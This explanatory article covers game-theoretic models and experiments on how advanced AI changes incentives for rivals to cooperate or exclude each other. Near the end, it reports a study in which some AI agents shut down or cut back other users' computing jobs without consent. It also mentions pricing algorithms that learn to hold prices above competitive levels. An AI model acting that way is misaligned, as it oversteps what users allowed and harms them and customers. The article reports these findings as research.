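# How advanced AI affects incentives for cooperation and exclusion among rivals

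## What rivals gain from working together, and what AI can change

Rivals are parties whose gains come partly at each other's expense but who may still gain from an agreement. Examples include two carmakers that share a battery plant, two states that trade while arming against each other, and an employer and its workers. How long an agreement lasts depends largely on how each side would fare without it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has included models of this since the mid-twentieth century.

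Advanced AI can change the incentive to cooperate through substitution, where a machine does work that one party used to need another to do. It can also create an incentive for exclusion. An AI system may be worth more to its owner if rivals have nothing comparable, which gives the owner a reason to keep them from getting, using or building one. These two effects need separate analysis because a company that no longer needs its rival's help may still want its rival's money.

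### Why rivals cooperate at all

The simplest way for rivals to gain from working together is to trade. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill has a blue cap but would prefer a red one, and Rose has a red cap but would prefer his. Swapping leaves both better off, even though nobody has made a new cap. *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), by the mathematician John Nash, assigns values to the goods in a larger trade. One man gives his partner a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, which are worth 8 to him and 9 to his partner. In return he gets a pen, a toy and a knife, which are worth 20 to him and 4 to his partner. He gains 12 and his partner gains 5.

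Some gains are possible only if both parties work at the same time. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms borrows David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat. If either stops, it makes no difference whether the other rows.

Any one rival may also be able to endanger all the others. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point to the nuclear power industry, which has its own organisation to inspect plants and spread good safety practice. They rate it above a similar programme in the chemical industry, possibly because the nuclear one is backed by a government regulator that can punish offenders. They argue that the shared danger among AI companies is that each cuts safety work to gain speed, leaving all of them in roughly the same competitive positions as before but with riskier systems. A pact on safety would leave the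 companies free to compete on everything else.

Cooperation among rivals can hurt outsiders. When firms agree to keep prices high, for example, they gain at their customers' expense, and antitrust law exists partly to prevent such agreements.

### Two payoff tables

Two parties can fail to make a deal even when both know it would help them. Suppose Bill and Rose each value their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. Each must decide whether to give their cap away or keep it, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is Bill's payoff, and the second is Rose's.

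| | Rose gives (cooperates) | Rose keeps (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives (cooperates)** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Bill keeps (defects)** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses these same numbers for the prisoner's dilemma, a game named after a story about two arrested accomplices who can each go free by confessing against the other. If Rose gives, Bill gets 4 by keeping and 3 by giving. If Rose keeps, he gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping is better for him either way, and Rose faces the same payoffs. So both keep and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had given.

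An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Here the only equilibrium is for both parties to keep. Both giving is not an equilibrium, because either party could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by keeping instead. The same holds for any payoffs that rank the outcomes in this order, from best to worst: defecting against a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone.

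Trust does not solve the problem. If Bill thinks Rose will give with probability p, he expects 3p from giving and 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, from keeping, so he loses 1 by giving however much he trusts her. Taking turns does not help either. Hume imagined two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer whose corn ripens later does not help with the first harvest, because the other would then have no reason to return the help, so both harvest alone. Meeting the same partner repeatedly can help, because the partner may respond to defection by defecting the next time.

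The stag hunt has a different structure. In the fable, which goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these typical payoffs:

| | Other hunts stag (cooperates) | Other hunts hare (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **One hunts stag (cooperates)** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **One hunts hare (defects)** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

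A hunter whose partner hunts stag does best to hunt stag too, getting 4 instead of 3. If the partner hunts hare, hunting hare is better, since it yields 3 instead of 0. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Both hunters prefer the first, but they may still end up in the second, because hunting stag is the better choice only for a hunter who is more than 75% sure that the other will do the same. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare.

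Askell and colleagues extend this comparison to any set of payoffs and identify five factors that favour cooperation: more trust that the other party will cooperate, a larger reward when both cooperate, a smaller loss for a party whose partner defects, a smaller gain from defecting on a partner who cooperates, and a worse result when both defect. Changing one payoff can have a large effect. If a hunter abandoned by the partner still came home with 2 instead of 0, hunting stag would be the better choice whenever the hunter was more than 50% confident that the partner would cooperate.

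How rivals can secure an agreement depends on which table describes their rivalry. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each side wants to break the agreement even if the other keeps it, so the agreement needs enforcement. In a stag hunt, each side wants to keep the agreement as long as the other does, so each needs assurance that the other will. In the model of a 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the race to build superintelligent AI is a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it, only while the chance of losing control of the AI is low. Above a certain threshold, the race becomes a stag hunt. If disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, that threshold is 10%.

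Neither table lets a party leave. If either party in the prisoner's dilemma could walk away, giving both a payoff of 2, mutual defection would no longer be an equilibrium, because a party getting 1 would rather leave. Both walking away would be an equilibrium. The parties would then do better than under mutual defection but still fall short of the 3 they could each get by cooperating, and the outcome would depend partly on how much leaving is worth.

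### Dividing the gains

Most agreements leave room for haggling. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, describes a seller who would accept as little as £50,000 for a house and a buyer who would pay up to £70,000. Both want a sale because it would create a gain of £20,000 for them to share, but each pound added to the price moves a pound of that gain from the buyer to the seller.

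What each can insist on depends on its fallback payoff, meaning what it gets if cooperation ends. (Bargaining theorists call this the disagreement point.) Write d₁ and d₂ for the two fallbacks and x₁ and x₂ for what the parties receive under the agreement. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that makes this product as large as possible:

(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂)

Nash set out conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet and proved that only the settlement with the largest product meets them. No other available agreement may be better for both parties, parties in identical positions must come out equal, and removing options that the two would not have chosen must not change the result. He also assumed that the bargainers are equally skilled and know each other's preferences. When they are dividing money, or anything else that both value unit for unit, each gets its fallback plus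 half of whatever is left over.

Suppose two parties can share 10 units if they cooperate, and each has a fallback of 2 if they don't. Cooperation adds 6 to the 4 they could get separately, and if they split the gain equally, each receives 2 + 3 = 5. If the first party's fallback rises to 6 while the second's stays at 2, cooperation adds only 2, and the split becomes 7 and 3.

| Fallbacks | Gain from cooperating | Split |
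|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 6 | 5 and 5 |
| 6 and 2 | 2 | 7 and 3 |

The second party is as productive as before and has the same alternatives, but it has lost 2 units because the first party needs it less. If the first party's fallback had risen to 8, nothing would have been left to share, so neither party would have had a reason to cooperate.

The 7 and 3 depend on what kind of fallback the 6 is. Muthoo distinguishes what a party earns while talks continue, which improves its bargaining position throughout, from an outside offer that it can take only by leaving the talks for good. An outside offer worth less than the party would get anyway changes nothing, because nobody believes it would leave for less. The other party only has to match a better one. If the first party would otherwise get 5 but has an outside offer of 6, it would get 6 and the second would keep 4. A machine that already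 does the partner's job during the negotiations looks more like the first kind of fallback, and a costly, permanent switch to a new system looks more like the second. In laboratory experiments, people often settle on whichever division is easiest to think of, so the formula predicts the direction of a change better than its exact size.

Nash's original setting also ruled out threats, because neither bargainer could affect the other without consent. Without that assumption, a party's fallback can be worse than what it had before it met the other. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, builds a model of humans and AI systems on this difference. Both sides can then accept a peaceful bargain that leaves the weaker one worse off than if they had never dealt with each other.

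### How much machines can replace

Substitution improves a party's fallback. Mohseni measures the fallback by independence, the fraction of its full output that a party can produce without the other side. If the first party in the example can make 10 units with its partner's help and 2 without it, its independence is 0.2. A machine that lets it make 6 alone raises its independence to 0.6. Mohseni applies the measure to AI systems that depend on humans, but it works equally well for a firm that depends on a supplier or a state that depends on its workers.

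In late 2026, AI systems have this kind of independence only partly, but it is growing. The strongest systems can work through long jobs by themselves, including programming that would take a professional a day or more. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, and they write most of the code at the companies that build them. People still choose most of the goals and check much of the work. The forum post on the AI race is a small example of this division of labour. AI models tried out variations on its game theory, looked for sources and errors, and wrote all the code for its interactive charts, while the human author checked the mathematics and wrote nearly all the prose.

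AI systems also still depend on people to supply chips, infrastructure and institutions. Mohseni names two developments that would end this dependence: AI able to do all the work humans do, and robots able to run the whole supply chain for computing. Neither is certain, and the dependence may continue if new tasks for people keep appearing. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whom Mohseni quotes, says people's bargaining power depends on their remaining indispensable in production.

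### Needing a rival and shutting one out

A party that needs nothing from a rival can still gain by sharing with it. Suppose a software company replaces a translation engine it licensed from a competitor with an AI system that works as well. The competitor sells in countries that the company does not reach, and with access to the AI system it would earn 5 more, of which 2 would come from customers it took from the company. Any fee between 2 and 5 would leave both better off. If they split the gain equally, the fee would be 3.5 and each would gain 1.5, which the company would give up by refusing access.

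A firm may also refuse to share its AI with a rival it depends on. Suppose two carmakers each earn 4 a year from a battery plant that neither could run alone, and one of them owns an AI system that designs better cars. With the same system, the partner would earn 3 more, but the two would then sell near-identical models, prices would fall, and the owner would lose 5. The partner would pay at most 3 for the system and the owner would want at least 5, so no sale takes place, even though they need each other at the plant. The partner could threaten to pull out of the plant unless it gets the system, but the owner has little reason to believe the threat because pulling out would cost the partner 4 a year.

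## How a machine substitute affects repeated cooperation

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting, but most rivals deal with each other many times. If one carmaker skimps on maintenance at a shared battery plant this year, its partner may stop contributing next year, and the first carmaker would lose its future earnings from the plant. A machine that can do the partner's job reduces that loss, which makes cheating more attractive even before anyone uses the machine.

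### How much the future must count

Game theorists use four letters for the payoffs in each round, which Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, define as follows:

- T, the temptation, is what a party gets by defecting while the other cooperates.
- R, the reward, is what each gets when both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, is what each gets when both defect.
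- S, the sucker's payoff, is what a party gets by cooperating while the other defects.

When both parties defect for good, cooperation has ended, so P is also each party's fallback payoff per round.

The discount factor, written δ, is the weight a party puts on the next round compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round counts as 9 now. A party may discount the future because it is impatient, or because the relationship might end before the next round.

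Suppose each party cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. A party that never cheats gets R in every round, worth R + δR + δ²R + … in total, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A party that cheats gets T once and P in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is what a party gains by cheating once. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the loss in each round after cooperation ends. S is not in the fraction, but it is lower than P, so neither party would go back to cooperating alone, which makes the threat to stop cooperating believable.

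The numbers below are invented to show how a machine could change the threshold.

| Situation | T | R | P | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Machine does part of the partner's job | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Machine does nearly all of it | 5 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.91 |
| Machine adds 1 to all three payoffs | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |

If δ is the chance of another round, a partnership must be expected to last 2 rounds in the first case, 3 in the second and 11 in the third. Once P reaches 3, cooperating is no better than going alone. The last row shows that a better fallback does not by itself weaken cooperation. A machine that is equally useful inside and outside the partnership changes neither the gain from cheating nor the loss from a break-up.

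A better fallback can leave both parties worse off. With a δ of 0.6 and no machine, they cooperate and get 3 each per round. If both get a machine that raises their fallback payoff P to 2, the δ needed to sustain cooperation rises above 0.6. Neither can then trust the other to cooperate, so they get only 2 each per round.

The condition must hold for each party separately. Suppose both have a δ of 0.8, and a machine raises one party's fallback to 2.8 while the other's stays at 1. The party with the machine would cheat, and the other would foresee this and not cooperate either. The agreement would survive if the other party's reward fell by 0.3 per round and the reward of the party with the machine rose by the same amount.

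Cooperation can also fail before the machine exists. In the first row with a δ of 0.6, suppose each round brings a 20% chance, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, that a machine arrives and makes the partner unnecessary from then on. Future cooperation then counts for only 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 per round, which is below the threshold. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) finds a similar effect in shrinking markets, where firms have less reason to keep to an understanding on prices because they will soon have little profit left to share.

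In laboratory experiments, people cooperate more often when the threshold allows it, but about half still defect. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. Most of the experiments used repeated games in which chance decided after each round whether there would be another. By their seventh game, 49% of participants cooperated in the first round when the threshold allowed it, compared with 14% when it did not.

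One reason is that a player cannot be sure what the other will do, and S is the price of guessing wrong. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore also test a stricter condition, under which cooperating is the better choice even for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to always defect. In the same letters, it is

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S)

With S at 0, this threshold is 0.6 without the machine and 0.8 when the machine raises P to 2. If the machine instead adds 1 to T, R and P, the threshold is still 0.67. It returns to 0.6 only if the machine also adds 1 to S, which means helping a party whose partner has just cheated. In the pooled data, 56% opened with cooperation when the threshold was met and 16% when it was not. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (2024) compares algorithms with people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and finds that largely the same factors determine how often both cooperate,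 although algorithms cooperate less than people when cooperation is very risky or not worthwhile.

### When cheating goes unnoticed

The formula assumes that a party learns of cheating after one round. If it takes k rounds, the cheat collects T in each of them before payoffs fall to P, and the condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Since δ is less than 1, raising it to a higher power makes it smaller, so δ itself has to be larger. Delay and a better fallback add to each other, as the lowest workable values of δ show:

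| Payoff after a break-up (P) | Noticed after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 2.8 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same kind of condition for two firms that keep prices high and can respond to a price cut only after a delay. They point out that even detailed sales figures may not help such firms much if the figures come out late.

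AI could shorten the delay between a partner's cheating and its detection. Software can compare deliveries, prices or sensor readings with what a partner promised, continuously instead of at a yearly audit. Faster detection helps cartels as much as anyone else. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews evidence from laboratories and real markets that pricing algorithms can learn to hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement between their owners. It is unclear how much of this comes from punishing price cuts, since some of the work it cites suggests that the algorithms instead stop trying other strategies too early.

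AI could lengthen the time it takes to notice that a partner has stopped cooperating. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models professors who pay research assistants poorly but promise a strong recommendation letter in return for hard work. Before generative AI, professors could judge effort from the results. Now an assistant can hand in polished routine work after very little thought, which Wang calls an "information-destroying shock" to the arrangement. The model is theoretical and has no data on actual assistants, but the same problem can arise in any partnership where one side judges the other by documents or code. Wang expects professors to respond by asking to see the process and by giving more weight to original ideas. AI companies face a similar problem, because a rival can train a new system internally long before releasing it.

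False alarms also make cooperation harder to sustain. In another model that Ivaldi and colleagues describe, a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether its rival has undercut it or customers have stayed away. It has to start a price war in either case, since otherwise the rival could always cut prices and blame low demand. If demand disappears in 20% of periods, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625, and above 50% no understanding can survive. An AI system that could distinguish a rival's price cut from a fall in demand would therefore help sustain cooperation, even if it were no faster than a human accountant.

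### When a market replaces favours

Economists studied how a better fallback affects cooperation long before machines could provide one. In *Reciprocal Exchange*, Kranton (1996) asks why people in some places trade favours with people they know, while people elsewhere buy from strangers. In her model, everyone produces one good and wants different goods at different times. Two people who know each other well can take turns helping, as long as the effort is below a certain limit. Anyone who refuses a favour below that limit loses the partner and has to use the market.

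In the market, buyers have to search for sellers, and they find each other faster when more people take part. A larger market therefore leaves people better off after a partnership ends, so partners stop doing each other the most burdensome favours. If people care enough about getting particular goods, a large enough market ends the favours altogether.

Trading favours also weakens the market, because people who do it stay out of the market and make it harder for others to use. In Kranton's model, newcomers choose whichever arrangement left people better off in the previous period. A market that starts below a critical size shrinks until it disappears, while one that starts above that size grows until it replaces favour trading. The outcome therefore depends on the market's initial size, and people can end up with the arrangement that makes them worse off on average.

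One of her examples is John Yellen's account of the !Kung, hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari desert. They shared meat from large kills, and their huts faced inward with the hearths outside, so neighbours could see what each family ate. After Botswana's government encouraged trade with them, families began to hoard goods, turned their huts away from each other and moved the hearths indoors. Trade had given families a better fallback if sharing ended, and the new privacy made it harder to notice who had stopped sharing.

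With a widely available AI system, as in a large market, a person who falls out with a partner can still get the work done. The tipping in Kranton's model might also carry over to AI, although the model contains no machines. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which AI agents generate data as they work and developers use that data to improve the agents. If that loop is strong, each partnership that breaks up in favour of AI slightly improves the AI that everyone still cooperating could fall back on.

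Macchiavello and Morjaria (2020), in *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain*, measured how a better alternative affects cooperation in practice. Rwandan coffee mills lend to farmers before the harvest, buy from them on credit during it and help them out afterwards, all on promises that no court would enforce. Macchiavello and Morjaria combined survey answers about these practices into an index. Mills may choose their locations partly because of how well farmers there cooperate, so the researchers used an engineering model of suitable mill sites to isolate the competition between mills that comes from geography.

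One more competing mill within 10 kilometres lowered the index by 0.28 standard deviations and farmers' revenue by about 8%. Farmers sold less coffee to mills and processed more at home, and home-processed coffee sells for less. The average mill in the study already had six competitors, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a monopolist gets its first competitor.

### Formal contracts and informal promises

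An enforceable contract can also serve as a fallback. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, model a firm that can offer a worker two bonuses. One depends on something a court could check, such as the number of items produced. The other depends on the firm's own judgement of what the worker really contributed, and the firm can refuse to pay it. A worker whom the firm has cheated never believes its promises again but will still accept a formal contract. The firm keeps its word if

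(profit with both bonuses − profit after breaking the promise)/r ≥ the informal bonus

Both profits are per period, and r is the firm's discount rate, so dividing by r gives the value today of all the profit the firm would lose.

Better measurement of the worker's output can make this condition easier or harder to meet. If the firm could make money with the formal contract alone, a more accurate measure raises the profit it would earn after breaking its promise. Once the measure is accurate enough, the firm would break any informal promise. Because the worker knows this, even promises that would otherwise have led to the best possible work are not credible. If the formal contract alone would lose money, a firm that broke its promise would have to close. More accurate measurement then only makes the relationship more valuable, so the firm can credibly promise a larger informal bonus.

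The working-paper version, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), includes a numerical example in which the formal measure is perfect at a score of 0 and more misleading at higher scores. At a discount rate of 8%, no informal bonus is possible below a score of about 0.9. As the score rises from there to about 3.2, the informal bonus grows because the formal contract becomes a worse fallback. Above 3.2, the formal contract alone loses money, and more accurate measurement instead supports a larger informal bonus. At a discount rate of 9%, neither kind of contract would work without the other when the score is between about 3.2 and 10.3.

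The same paper describes Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, where workers earned about half their income from piece rates, a fixed payment for each item produced, and the rest from a bonus based on a supervisor's judgement. The piece rates helped make the workers so productive that the company had a lot to lose by cheating them on the bonus. At IBM, by contrast, employees stopped believing in the company's promise of lifetime employment as its prospects worsened in the early 1990s. Both cases fit the model, but the three economists chose them to illustrate it, so they don't test it.

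When a manager and a team already get by on formal targets, AI that measures work more accurately may destroy the goodwill that covered everything the targets left out. But it may make the manager's other promises believable if targets alone were too crude to run the business on.

### Larger gains and better partners

AI can also make the partnership more profitable. Suppose it raises P from 1 to 2 and T from 5 to 6, but also raises R from 3 to 4.5 because the machine is most useful when the two parties pool their skills. The threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Wang's model of research assistants allows for both possibilities. AI that automates routine work reduces the demand for assistants, while AI that makes skilled people more productive can make small, strong teams more valuable.

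Growth has a similar effect because it makes future profits larger than present ones. For two firms sharing a market that grows by 20% each period, Ivaldi and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of 0.42 instead of 0.5. But fast growth also tends to attract entrants. In a market that isn't growing, a 20% chance in each later period that an entrant competes away that period's profits would raise the threshold to 0.56.

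A cheat loses one partner in all these examples, but may lose every partner where people can choose whom to deal with. Kranton mentions long-distance traders in the eleventh-century Mediterranean who shared information about dishonest agents and punished them together. If such a boycott reduces a cheat's payoff from 1 to 0, the threshold in the first example falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, emphasises that cooperation in big groups depends on who meets whom, what they know about each other and which punishments they can carry out. AI could help people learn about each other by making records of past conduct easier to keep and search.

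However, a boycott works by making the cheat's fallback worse, and a machine substitute limits how bad that fallback can get. If the cheat can still earn 2 with an AI system, the threshold is 0.67 no matter how many people refuse to deal with him, unless the boycott includes whoever supplies the AI.

The reliable partner might also be a machine. In the experiments of *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an AI partner cooperated in the first round of nearly every repeated game. Hadfield and Koh note that developers may be able to design agents that do not shirk, which would reduce the need for monitoring. They also discuss programs that can read each other's code. If each cooperates only when the other's code is identical to its own, cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round, because switching to a program that cheats would immediately trigger the other's defection. This is difficult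 to apply to today's AI agents because they are neural networks, and reading a neural network does not reveal what it will do the way reading a short program does.

People may not pick machine partners for their reliability. According to the review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), whether people choose to keep an artificial partner is linked to how warm and competent it seems, beyond how well it performs.

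## Experiments on cooperation when machines are present

The repeated-game model predicts that people will cooperate less if a machine could replace their partner. To test this, an experimenter would let players use a machine after a partnership ends and change nothing else. Most experiments so far have made other changes. Some tell players that others in their group may be using AI, and many more pair players with a machine instead of a person. In both cases, a player who stops cooperating has no new alternative to their partner.

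### When others may be using AI

In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) at the University of Bonn had 241 people play two games online in groups of four. In the public goods game, each player has 20 tokens. A player earns 1 for each token kept, while each token put into the common pot pays 0.4 to each of the four players. A contributed token therefore earns the group 1.6 but returns only 0.4 to the giver, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players. In the weakest-link game, each player divides 20 hours between a private project, which pays 1 per hour, and a joint project, which pays every player 1.6 for each hour put in by whoever contributed least.

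The main comparison is between two sets of about 80 people, none of whom could use AI. One set knew that nobody else in their group could use it either, while the other knew that some group members might. Contributions to the pot averaged 9.53 tokens in the first set and 7.39 in the second, which is 22% lower. Hours in the joint project were 18% lower in the second set, at 10.4 compared with 12.62. Both differences are only just statistically significant (p = 0.042 and 0.031).

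Atella-Suri and Kube had expected the hours to rise because they thought players would learn from an AI adviser that everyone does best when all contribute everything. But the weakest-link game resembles a stag hunt, in which even small doubts about the other players can deter cooperation. A player choosing between 20 hours and none should pick 20 only if more than 62.5% sure that all three others will do the same, which requires about 85% confidence in each of them. Participants who thought others might use AI expected less effort from them (9.41 hours instead of 11.38) and felt less close to them.

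They had some reason to be unsure. The researchers asked two chatbots for advice on the public goods game 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing everything 54 times and nothing 43 times.

People's basic attitude to cooperation changed much less. Participants were asked what they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. In the first set, 73% gave more when others gave more, compared with 80% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These conditional cooperators responded less strongly in the second set, raising their contributions by about 0.14 tokens less for each extra token the others gave. Everyone played each game only once, so nobody could find out whether the suspicion was justified.

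### Machines as partners

People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found it in all five games they tested. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), 49% of participants cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when an AI made the other player's decision, compared with 57% when a human made it. The penalty did not appear when participants were unsure whether a human or an AI was deciding. This seems to conflict with the Bonn result, where suspicion alone was enough to produce a penalty, but the Bonn participants suspected people of taking AI advice rather than letting an AI decide for them.

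The kind of machine also matters. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Before choosing, each partner sent the other two messages. Some students played other students, and the rest played GPT-4 agents that the researchers had instructed to be cooperative, selfish or fair. The fair agents were meant to balance both sides' interests, with a slight preference for their own.

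Students cooperated as much with the fair agents as with human partners, but 0.52 standard deviations less with the cooperative agents and 0.97 less with the selfish ones. The cooperative agents always kept their promises, so students who met several of them could learn that exploiting them was safe. The fair agents sometimes agreed to cooperate and then defected. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign of human-like reciprocity, but they varied whole personas rather than promise-breaking alone, so some other trait of the fair agents may explain the higher cooperation. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* suggests that a perfectly cooperative machine might do badly because people may feel less obliged to return its favours.

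People cooperate more with an always-cooperative partner when they interact with it repeatedly. In Harrell and Traeger's *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (2025), participants played repeatedly with a pre-programmed partner. Their odds of cooperating were 2.3 times as high with a partner that always cooperated, and 2.5 times as high with one that copied their last move (tit-for-tat), as with one that chose at random.

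Talking increases cooperation even more. In *Playing Against the Machine*, 234 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Given the payoffs (T = 37, R = 30, P = 17, S = 0), this was well above the 35% chance needed to meet the basic threshold for cooperation and the 65% needed to meet the stricter one. Even so, people cooperated in only 49% of rounds when they couldn't chat. A single conversation before the first round raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point more.

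With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with another human, though the gap shrank with experience. The most common strategy was unconditional cooperation with the AI and tit-for-tat with humans. The experiment had no human pairs playing without chat, so it could not test whether the machine penalty exists in this game without conversation.

The penalty may also disappear when players cannot see who did what. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people who saw only their group's combined results contributed nearly the same amount whether a bot in the group was labeled human or AI.

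Playing against a machine also allows a cleaner test of the theory, because the experimenter can tell people exactly what the machine will do. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, told participants that their computer opponent would cooperate until they defected and then defect forever. This removes doubt about the partner and any wish to be kind to it. Even so, only 1–3% of participants always made the theoretically optimal choice, and only 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, found that the theoretical threshold predicts people's behaviour better against algorithms that maximise profit than against ones that imitate humans. A better fallback should therefore shift average behaviour, but not everyone will stop cooperating as soon as their δ falls below the threshold.

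### Machines playing machines

When both rivals hand their decisions to software, people's feelings about machines no longer affect the outcome. The 2026 version of *Algorithmic Cooperation* compares pairs of people with pairs of Q-learning algorithms, simple programs that learn by trial and error which move earns the most after each result. Both kinds of pair played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, under twelve combinations of three R values and four δ values. The human results for four of these combinations came from 240 new participants, and the rest came from earlier studies.

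People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. With R at 40 and δ at 0.75, people cooperated about 60% of the time and the algorithms 0.35%. With R at 48 and δ at 0.5, people cooperated 42% of the time and the algorithms never did. Cooperation passes even the stricter threshold in both cases, so the algorithms' low cooperation rates can't be explained simply by cooperation being unprofitable. Algorithms that experimented far more during training cooperated more than people only when δ was 0.95 and R was 40 or 48, and then by just 2 to 4 percentage points.

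The algorithms also punished differently. Many learned win-stay-lose-shift, in which both sides defect for one round after one cheats and then return to cooperating. The cheater then loses only R − P, once, so the threshold becomes (T − R)/(R − P). With R at 40 that is 0.67, compared with 0.4 when punishment lasts forever. When the pairings kept changing during training, however, many algorithms learned permanent punishment instead. Q-learning is much simpler than the language models behind today's AI agents, so the cooperation rates may not carry over to them.

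Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, simulated groups of AI agents and "players" that stood in for humans, with no human participants. Each contribution was 1, the game multiplied the pot by r, and everyone in the group got an equal share. The players' tendency to cooperate evolved over thousands of generations, as strategies with higher payoffs spread.

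In a group of five, a player who contributes 1 gets back r/5, and so loses by contributing unless r is at least 5. Agents that always cooperate do not change this, because they add the same amount to every player's share, including the shares of players who give nothing. In the simulations, the players behaved as before, so such agents raised total cooperation only by their own contributions. When players could set the agents' behaviour, they made the agents cooperate but kept defecting themselves, so the result was no better.

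What did work was having the agents copy the player. Suppose a fraction ρ of a player's k neighbours are copying agents. By contributing, the player now brings in ρk extra contributions and gets back r(1 + ρk)/(k + 1). Contributing pays if

r ≥ (k + 1)/(1 + ρk)

In a group of five, the multiplier needed for cooperation falls from 5 with no copying agents to 2.5 when they make up a quarter of a player's neighbours, and to 1.67 when they make up half. This result relies on two generous assumptions: that the agents know what the player will do even though everyone moves at the same time, and that the player pays nothing for the agents' contributions. A firm might not want its agent to copy a rival so faithfully if the agent were spending the firm's own money.

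### An agent for each user

Rivals are more likely to send their own AI agents than to share one. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured what this costs a group. They built 77 scenarios in which several users want things from the same limited resource. In each, they compared a single agent serving everyone (a coordinator) with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. These are the results for two of Anthropic's models:

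| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator / separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator / separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| Queue for merging code | Share of the best possible value | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, displaced patients rebooked | 84% / 71% | 74% / 65% |

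In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, the coordinator honored a user's special request about twice as often.

Little of this looks like deliberate defection. In the computing scenarios, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, other agents nearly always relayed the special request, but the agent placing the order had seen it in time in only 47–67% of cases. Blocking the order until that agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% from just rerunning them. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team to 95%, above the coordinator.

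However, GPT and Qwen agents shut down or cut back other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value overall, but a higher total doesn't help a user whose job was shut down.

The users' requests competed, but the experiment offered no reward for breaking an agreement and no way to leave the group. It therefore measures how badly agents coordinate, but provides little evidence about whether rivals would want them to coordinate.

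### A machine instead of a human partner

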